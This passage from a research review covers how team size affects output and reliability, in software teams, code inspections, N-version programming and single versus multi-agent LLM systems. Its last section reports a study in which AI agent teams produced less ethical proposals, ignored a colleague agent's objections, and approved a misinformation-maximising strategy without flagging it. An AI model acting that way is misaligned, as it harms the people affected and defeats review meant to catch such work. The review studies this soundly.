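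Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their paper's title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each pulled less hard as the group grew. They chose 58 projects with at least 50 developers each from the 100 most copied on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The data contain 581,353 commits by 30,845 people. They measured weekly output by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new.

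They counted as a team member anyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days, because fewer than 10% of developers came back after a longer break. This can make output per member look low, since somebody who sends in one small fix remains a member for the next 42 weeks. Output per member fell steeply as teams grew. Doubling the team added only about 10% to total output measured in characters (β = 0.14), or 19% measured in commits (β = 0.25). The decline remained when they left out people with only one commit. It was much smaller when they divided output by the number of people active that week, but doubling the team still cut the number of characters per active developer by 22%.

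The two groups also disagreed about whether commits measure output. Scholtes and colleagues found that the average size of a commit varied by up to six orders of magnitude between weeks with similar numbers of commits. They added that n active developers must make at least n commits, so the minimum number of commits rises in proportion to team size. Developers in large teams also tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts with colleagues, so counting commits overstates a large team's output.

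Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, showed that this last argument is wrong. Suppose that the most active developer makes 10 commits and the others make progressively fewer. Five developers might then make 32 commits and 25 developers 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits. They also pointed out that edit distance has its own problem, because changing a single character can close a serious security hole. They attributed the conflicting results to the choice of projects. In their own data, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 contributors, whereas the other group had studied only large projects.

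### A larger sample

For *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and two colleagues built a sample that covered small and large teams evenly. Three of the four had also worked on the 2015 study. About 90% of the GitHub projects that met their main criteria had 15 or fewer developers, and a random sample would have contained very few large teams, so they drew the same number of projects from each of ten size bands, from 2 to 1,711 developers. After removing duplicates and projects that were not really software, they had 201 projects with more than 3 million commits in total.

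As teams grew, output per head fell on all eight measures, including commits, characters, lines of code and the number of functions changed. Doubling the team reduced output per head by between 13% and 21%, so total output still rose by 58% to 74%. However, size alone explained at most 11% of the variation, and small teams of the same size differed greatly.

The study's headline figure is a larger fall, 22% to 30% per head. It comes from comparing teams whose developers edit the code of a similar number of colleagues and make a similar share of their edits to other people's code. But developers in larger teams tend to edit the code of more colleagues, and those who do so produce more, so holding that number constant may remove a benefit of growth. The number may also be partly a result of high output, because somebody who writes a lot will touch more people's code. The 13% to 21% is probably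 the better guide for a manager deciding whether to double a team.

| Study | Who counts as the team | Measure of output | β | Total output when the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Active in the same 5 days | File edits | 1.33 | × 2.5 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Active in the past 295 days | Commits; characters | 0.25; 0.14 | × 1.2; × 1.1 |
| Gote and colleagues, size alone | Active in the same 42 weeks | Eight measures | 0.66 to 0.80 | × 1.6 to 1.7 |
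| Gote and colleagues, similar teams | Active in the same 42 weeks | Eight measures | 0.48 to 0.64 | × 1.4 to 1.6 |

Gote and colleagues also suggest how a study could mistakenly find a positive effect of team size. Suppose that in teams where each developer edits one colleague's code, output per head falls from 10 units with three members to 8 with six. In teams where each developer edits three colleagues' code, it falls from 16 with six members to 13 with twelve. A sample made up mostly of three-member teams of the first kind and twelve-member teams of the second would show output per head rising from 10 to 13, although it falls with size in both kinds of team. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

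### Why the studies disagree

Gut and Goldman, who belonged to neither group, ran both methods on both sets of projects. If the choice of projects explained the dispute, the two methods should have agreed whenever they used the same projects. Instead, each method mostly gave its usual answer. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team:

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2015 study |
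|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| The same, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Sornette and colleagues estimated β separately for each 250-day period, then averaged only the estimates that differed clearly from zero. Gut and Goldman discovered this filter only when they could not otherwise reproduce the 2014 results. It tends to discard periods in which extra developers made little difference. Including those periods lowered the average β by about 15%, which would reduce a β of 4/3 to about 1.14.

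The 2015 method was biased in the other direction. Developers often work on a program privately before publishing it, then upload the existing code in the project's first months. In the records, this looks like a huge amount of output from a team of one or two. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects with a positive effect from 29 to 76.

Even with both corrections and the same projects, output grows faster than the team in 85% of projects by one method and 37% by the other. Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of the length of the time windows, which could be large. Before a release, for example, twice as many developers as usual might be active over five days, each working longer hours. Output would then more than double, while the number of people active in the past 295 days would hardly change. A high β in five-day windows could therefore show only that deadlines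 make people work harder.

Small teams may be an exception to the general decline. Gut and Goldman cite a study by Murić and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than the team, though the effect weakened beyond ten members. The most productive teams also divided their work very unequally. The study calculated an effective team size from each member's share of the work. Four people who contribute equally have an effective size of 4, but if one of them does 85% of the work and the others do 5% each, it is about 1.8. Output per head was higher where the effective size was lower. Brooks had recommended something similar, with a few very good programmers writing most of the code and everyone else supporting them, like the staff around a surgeon.

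The finding that output per head falls in larger teams has held up better. In *Oops!...I did it again* (2025), Hoess, Paradis and colleagues repeated the 2022 analysis on ten projects, using four different programs to extract data from code histories. Output per head fell with team size in all four data sets, even though the programs often gave different results for basic facts such as the number of commits.

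The extra work of coordinating in larger teams could explain the decline. *Big Data = Big Insights?* found lower output in teams whose members made a larger share of their edits to other people's code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) had also found that developers produce less when they edit colleagues' code than when they edit their own. ZF2, a framework for building websites, had the steepest decline among the large projects in the 2015 study. As the team grew, its developers had to edit the code of more colleagues, and its total output fell by almost half each time the team doubled in size.

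However, a project's age could produce the same pattern. By the time a project is well known, its founders may have written most of the code, and hundreds of users may be sending in small corrections. Output per head then falls even if contributors don't hinder each other. High output can also lead to a large team, because useful software attracts users, some of whom become contributors. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that their projects were top performers from a much larger population. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning developers to teams of different sizes.

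### Team size and software quality

None of these size studies measures error rates. To calculate a step error rate, a researcher needs to know how many parts a team attempted and how many it got wrong. Code histories show a bug only after somebody found and fixed it, and a popular project has more users to find its bugs. Changes that reviewers rejected often do not appear in the main history.

Mistakes can increase measured output. If a developer writes 1,000 characters of faulty code and a colleague replaces every one of them, the team's output measured by edit distance is 2,000, twice what it would be if the code had been right the first time. Commit counts have the same problem, since every bug fix is another commit. A large team could therefore have a high β because its members spend their time repairing each other's work.

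Function points, which count what a program does for its users, come closer to measuring accepted output. According to Gut and Goldman, Lavazza and colleagues used function points to analyze industrial projects and in most cases found no statistically clear economies or diseconomies of scale. Projects written in Java and Visual Basic showed economies, while those in PL/I, an older programming language, showed diseconomies. But function points don't measure how many faults a program contains either.

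A study of five open-source projects found that modules with more work by newcomers from outside the project had more bug fixes per line of code, and concluded that developer turnover harms quality. Hoess and colleagues later repeated the study with their four data-extraction programs, and only one program's data supported that conclusion. In one project, two of the programs missed most of the modules because they skipped code files whose names lacked the usual ending.

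*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) measures how long open-source projects took to fix publicly catalogued security flaws. The median was 29 days in projects with fewer than 5 core developers, 20 days in those with 5 to 50, and 61 days in larger ones. This fits the idea that a medium-sized team has enough experts without needing too much coordination, but the association is weak. Of two flaws from projects of different sizes, the one in the project with more core developers took longer to fix only about 55% of the time. Projects with more files were also slower, so some of the delay may come from having more code to search and test.

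## Experiments on code review and duplicated work among people

Code histories leave out most of the mistakes that colleagues catch before release, so measuring how much checking contributes to a team's reliability requires counting the errors at each stage. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) did this for IBM's formal method of inspecting programs.

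A Fagan inspection needs about four people: a moderator (preferably from another project), the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each studies the material alone, and then they meet for up to two hours. One of them, usually the programmer, explains every piece of logic while the others look for errors. They note each error without discussing how to fix it. The programmer makes the repairs afterwards, and if these change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

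At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and early tests found another 8 per thousand. No more errors turned up in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The inspections caught 82% of the known errors, or about 170 out of 205. Without inspections or tests, Aetna would have been using a program with about 200 errors.

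The 82% comes from a single program and is a share of only the errors that were eventually found. It also took several people two rounds of meetings to reach, so one colleague reading the code alone may catch far less than the 80% that the reviewer of the 100-part job caught.

The inspections seem to have saved more time than they took. Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62 programmer-days, and the project took 46.5, including the inspection meetings. A forecast is a weaker comparison than a second team building the same program without inspections would have been. Fagan also reports that repairs cost 10 to 100 times less early in a project than late in it.

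### Whether a third or fourth reviewer helps

By the 1990s researchers agreed that inspections find defects, but Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, considered the economics of inspections uncertain. One release of software for a Lucent Technologies telephone switch could require 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested smaller teams on a live Lucent project to write a compiler for the switch. For each piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose both the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the reviewers themselves, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months.

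Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. No teams of three were tested, but a third reviewer would probably have added little, since the third and fourth together added nothing measurable. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs made no difference either. When the programmer had to fix the defects the first pair found before the second pair could start, the median wait doubled from about 10 working days to 20, though only four inspections were done this way.

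Reviewers hardly ever reported the same defect before the meeting, and the median overlap was zero in teams of both sizes, so duplicated reports do not seem to explain why the extra reviewers made no clear difference. The low overlap is only weak evidence that reviewers' findings were independent, because a typical inspection found about four defects, which leaves little room for overlap. It also does not show whether reviewers tended to miss the same defects. Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were the problem, because larger teams dismissed more of the issues that members brought, perhaps including real defects, and did not find more new ones. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from larger teams, because it compared only 13 four-person inspections with 26 two-person ones.

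Only 18% of the issues that reviewers recorded at meetings were true defects. Another 60% led to changes in style or readability, and 22% needed no change.

Most software teams now use a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen and comment on it before it joins the main code. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in 2013. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code and produced better solutions to problems. Counting defects therefore understates the value of review to a human team, whose members remember some of what they read.

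### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicated work gives a better test of independence than review, because a computer can compare the results on very many inputs. In N-version programming, N people or teams write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each answer. By the 1980s engineers were relying on a two-version form of it in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed. Someone had also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists, on the theory that voting would make up for the versions' lower quality.

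All this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program for part of an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each answer had 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed if it got any of them wrong.

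The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other and sent their questions by email. Each version then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all the versions. Finally, the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

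Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the million inputs. The average version failed on about 700 of them.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Three or more failed together 704 times in the million tests, compared with less than once expected. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those inputs, although it had only 936 failures in all.

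*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for three program versions voting together, compared with 700 in a million for one version. Voting therefore reduced failures about 18-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, a reduction of more than 600-fold.

A committee of all 27 versions would have done better, though few customers would pay for that many. No more than 8 versions failed on any one input, so the majority would have been right every time. This fits Aksu's result that shared difficulties set a lower limit on a vote's error rate only where most voters get the answer wrong.

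### Why separate programmers fail together

Some of the students had made the same mistake in a condition that depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. They calculated the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was 0°, but forgot that 180° also means the points are in line. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

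Knight and Leveson found that versions could fail on the same input even when their faults seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that accounts for this. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. On any one input, versions fail independently of each other. But some inputs are harder than others, and over all inputs

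probability that two versions both fail = e² + variance of the difficulty

where e is the average failure rate. If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and simple multiplication works. Otherwise two versions fail together more often than e², even if their authors have never met.

When failures are rare, a small variation in difficulty is enough to make two versions fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 3.5% of inputs are hard, each version has a 2% chance of failing on each hard input, and no version ever fails on the rest. Then the average failure rate, e, is 0.07%, the same as in the experiment. Two versions both fail on 3.5% × 2% × 2% of inputs, or 14 in a million, compared with about 0.5 in a million (e²) if failures were independent. The counts in the experiment imply that two versions picked at random both failed on about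 13 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson offered a second explanation, compatible with the first. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. Compilers and tests may catch most of the unusual slips, leaving mainly common misunderstandings. In that case, testing improves each program but makes the remaining errors more alike.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programmers were students on a class project with no rigorous method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small program left little room for different solutions. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, the programmers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

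Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also thought that counting identical faults was a mistake, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and they found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. UCLA's 64-page specification told programmers which algorithms to use, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left the choice open. As for the students' inexperience, one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

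A later NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, and it strengthened their side because its method was close to UCLA's. Three versions voting together failed 0.02% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% for one version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.01% at most, so correlation at least doubled it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA paper, notes that duplicating hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but that design faults in software may not be independent.

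The objection about size is harder to answer because all of these programs were short. Large systems often fail at the interfaces between modules, which none of the experiments tested.

Knight and Leveson objected to trusting N-version programming with lives based on the untested assumption that versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. Aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years of running one system. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes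 people retrying the method.

### When one person checks another

To estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake that a colleague fails to notice, many nuclear engineers use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst first estimates N, the probability that the second person would fail if the two people's errors were independent. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed.

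The table applies these formulas to two checkers who each miss 1% of errors:

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With N = 1% | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the second checker repeats the first one's miss half the time and otherwise has an independent chance of error. The pair therefore misses 50 times as many errors as multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. More careful checkers don't close this gap. If each missed only 0.1% of errors, the pair would still miss 0.05%, because the second checker would still catch only about half of the errors the first missed.

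A 1980 draft of the handbook, made public by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), describes independence as "most unusual" when one person checks another's work. It tells analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, or when the people have similar training and status. In one example, a person checks the arithmetic in their own tax return. Dependence is high if they add a column of figures in the same direction as before, and low if they start from the other end. If the taxpayer gives an accountant a believable but false list of expenses, dependence is complete, because the accountant has nothing to check it against.

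Engineers have used these fractions for over forty years without a documented basis, according to Yang and Park (2026) in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Yang and Park estimated dependence from student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions (high dependence is 50%). But each estimate rests on one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the same operator performed both actions, so the results provide little evidence about checks by a second person.

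Evidence from hospitals suggests that double checks are seldom independent in practice. Human Reliability, a consultancy, cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff carried out more than 90% of mandatory double checks, but only 1% of the checks were independent. A nurse who hears the expected dose before looking at the label is likely to read that dose on it.

The 27 programmers did much better than this. When one version failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input about 1.9% of the time, which is below even THERP's "low dependence" level. The programmers had worked alone, some of them 3,000 miles apart, without seeing each other's code. Because each version failed so rarely on its own, even this slight dependence made three-version voting more than 30 times less reliable than it would have been if the failures were independent.

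People's errors are therefore correlated even under good conditions, and probably more so when one person reads another's work. In the 100-part job, an independent second reviewer raises end-to-end success from 82% to 96%. Under high dependence, a second reviewer raises it only to 89%, and a third to 93%. If the second reviewer works in a different way and dependence falls to low, success reaches 95% with two reviewers.

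## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

Researchers can have an agent do a job alone and then again as part of a team, because it starts each run with no memory of the last one. An engineer would remember the first attempt. Researchers can also keep the model, tools and instructions the same, so that only the arrangement of the team changes.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared one agent with the four arrangements described earlier: independent workers, an orchestrator with workers, a team of peers, and a mixture of the last two. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. Most teams had three workers, or four agents counting the orchestrator.

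The table shows average success rates and the ratio of each team's failure rate to that of a single agent. A ratio above 1 means the team failed more often.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Failure ratio, independent | Failure ratio, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
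| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

The study's two most quoted results, a gain of 80.8% and a loss of 70%, are relative changes. Scores rose from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis with an orchestrator, and fell from 56.8% to 17.0% on planning with independent agents. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

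Financial analysis is easy to divide. In one example, the orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another and operations to a third, then combined their findings. But independent agents achieved about 20 points of the 28-percentage-point gain without an orchestrator, so most of it probably came from searching more widely.

In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. One agent can make a wall in three turns. An orchestrated team gave the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues think that messages used up the budget these teams needed for planning. This explanation can't account for why independent agents did worst, since they send no messages. They may have had too few turns each, or their combined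 outputs may not have made a usable plan.

An orchestrator caught some kinds of error. Single agents failed to use facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated teams. Mixed teams, which had the most complicated rules for passing messages, had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams coordinated only by an orchestrator.

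Two smaller experiments varied the mix of models and the number of agents. In the first, teams that combined strong and weak models under an orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In the second, which tested teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash teams did best with seven, while peer teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

### The 17.2-fold figure

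In a Google blog post in January 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator reduced this to 4.4 times. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. Single agents in the study failed between 37% and 68% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a 17.2-fold increase would put the failure rate above 100%.

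Kim and colleagues separate two measures in the revised paper. One is the task-level ratio shown in the table above. On SWE-bench Verified, independent agents failed on 55.6% of tasks and single agents on 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. That range fits independent agents on three of the six benchmarks, but the ratios across the whole table run from 0.57 to 1.92.

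The 17.2 and the 4.4 are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. The paper gives no formula for them, and they are hard to reconcile with its other results. Independent agents do not coordinate, and the paper records no coordination failures for them. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and their rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are also the same as in January, before the researchers added the last two benchmarks, and the success rates printed beside them match the averages for the first four.

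Amplification did little to explain which systems succeeded. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a system's success rate from features such as its model, tools and arrangement. Amplification on its own had no detectable effect (p = 0.66, when the usual threshold is 0.05). But the better a single agent scored, the more an arrangement with high amplification lost.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Kim and colleagues present this combined effect as their second main finding because it holds up when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.03, as in the revised preprint). However, the effect was not among the three that survived a separate correction for testing 19 predictors at once. Each arrangement also has a single amplification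 value for all benchmarks, and independent agents have by far the highest. The finding may therefore mean only that independent agents do the most harm where one agent is already good. On SWE-bench Verified, using independent agents raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 15% to 40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 30%.

None of this tests redundancy, because the independent agents took no vote and two right answers could not outvote a wrong one.

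### The 45% rule

The same regression produced the study's practical advice, which is to use a single agent if it already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

with the score in standardised units. This reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% success, and is negative for higher scores.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be much lower or higher. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities within a benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the declining benefit of teams their most robust result, but the term that holds up in their checks shows only that systems do better on tasks where one agent does well, not that teams help less on those tasks.

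In tests on 16 combinations of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted in 15 whether a team would beat one agent. But each score came from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way, and the comparison used the best of the four teams. If the single agent and all four teams were equally good, one of the teams would still come first by chance about 80% of the time. The nine correct predictions that a team would win are therefore weak evidence for the rule.

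The other seven cases, where one agent scored 45% or more, are better evidence. Even the best team did worse than the single agent in six of them, although luck favoured the teams. The rule is also less useful than its 94% success rate implies for a developer who has to choose one arrangement in advance. On Terminal-Bench, six models scored below the threshold when working alone. Adding an orchestrator helped two of them, hurt two and made no difference to the other two.

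The full formula explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler version using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-back configurations. But when the researchers tried three newer models on web research, the formula predicted that the mixed arrangement would be best for all three, and that arrangement was best for none. An orchestrator or a team of peers beat the single agent each time, by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the published version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

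Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in a preregistered study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Another model played a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The single agent handled the whole conversation. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' basic checks, and tied in the other. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. With no limit on token use, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

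This result is weaker evidence against teams in general than it seems, because the team had a design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when it told the database agent to change a record, the agent followed the instruction exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The tie also became a 10-point win for the team when a different model played the simulated customer.

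Yang and Shi also accounted for a statistical bias in any such rule. An agent that is lucky on its test tasks gets a high score, which makes its team look unhelpful by comparison. Luck therefore makes teams appear to help weak agents and harm strong ones even if they do neither, so Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on the other companies' tasks. The benefit of a team still seemed to fall as ability rose, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the opposite.

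### Whether extra computation explains the gains

The title of a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, *More Agents Is All You Need*, became the slogan of the optimistic view. They had copies of a model answer the same question separately and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose with the number of copies. The copies never communicated, so the result showed the benefit of repeated attempts and voting. It is consistent with the poor results of Kim and colleagues' independent agents, which did not vote.

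Many later papers compared a communicating team with one quick answer from one model and credited the whole improvement to teamwork. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to see how much of the improvement remained when the single model could also make several attempts. Teams had beaten one quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those no longer favoured the team.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a rule for interpreting comparisons with unequal resources. If a single agent does as well as a team while using no more resources, the benefits of the team's coordination do not outweigh its overhead. But if the team does better, that is evidence of good coordination only if the single agent had at least as many resources available.

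This rule helps interpret the study by Kim and colleagues, whose budgets were less equal than they intended. They report matching reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per task, but they also report limiting the single agent to 10 turns, while three workers with three turns in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the orchestrated team 27.7, and the team needed about three times as many tokens for each success. The teams' losses on planning are convincing because they lost despite doing more work. The gain on financial analysis is less convincing because a single agent with 28 turns might have closed much of the gap.

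Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and gave one agent the same limit as a whole team. The questions required several facts in combination, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain author was born. They tested four models on two sets of questions, with five designs for the team. One design had workers take successive steps, another had them debate, and a third had them answer separately before a judge chose. The table shows average accuracy:

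| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

One agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best, except at the smallest budget, which allows almost no reasoning. But its lead had nearly disappeared at a budget of 5,000 tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four models, some teams scored slightly higher. The budgets were upper limits, and the Gemini models often stopped well short of them when working alone. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the step-by-step team and still did better.

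Tran and Kiela have a mathematical argument for why one agent should win. Let C be everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team member receives about it. Then

lowest possible error rate using C ≤ lowest possible error rate using M

because an agent with C could always write the same messages itself and answer from those. If the drone's sensor manual says "height in feet" and the summary says only "height", no amount of thought about the summary will recover the unit. But the argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, and that team members have no other sources of information.

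To test the first assumption, the researchers replaced some of the text's tokens with random ones. With 30% replaced, a single agent running Qwen3-30B still did better than the step-by-step team. With 70% replaced, the team did clearly better, perhaps because working in stages helped it separate signal from noise. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

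The two systems often failed on the same questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, both failed on 714 of 1,175 questions, compared with about 560 if their failures had been independent. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have been right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for the single agent. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the team got wrong, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

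### Requirements that belong to nobody's part

The benchmarks above score each task as right or wrong. Real work also has requirements that apply to the whole job, such as obeying the law, and these can get lost when an orchestrator divides the job. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two imaginary businesses. A consultancy wrote proposals for ten clients, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans, in situations based on real US enforcement cases. A software team wrote a program to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

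The researchers gave each piece of work a business score and an ethics score. For the proposals, a model assigned the ethics score using the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams had higher business scores and lower ethics scores on average than single agents. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' work less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more assignments, which raised their ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

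The traces suggest how the requirements got lost. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, whereas a single agent handled the whole problem. When an agent in the consultancy objected, colleagues often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software team, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague who reviewed the proposal had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

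The researchers designed the tasks so that business and ethics conflict, so a lower ethics score partly results from a higher business score. The teams and single agents also used the same model but different amounts of computation, so some of the business gain may come from the extra computation. The ethics gap also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-5 mini's teams often did worse at business because the agents failed to send emails in the right format. The paper's first title stated that AI organisations "are" more effective but less aligned, and Shen and colleagues later changed "are" to "can be".

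### When an equal budget is the wrong test

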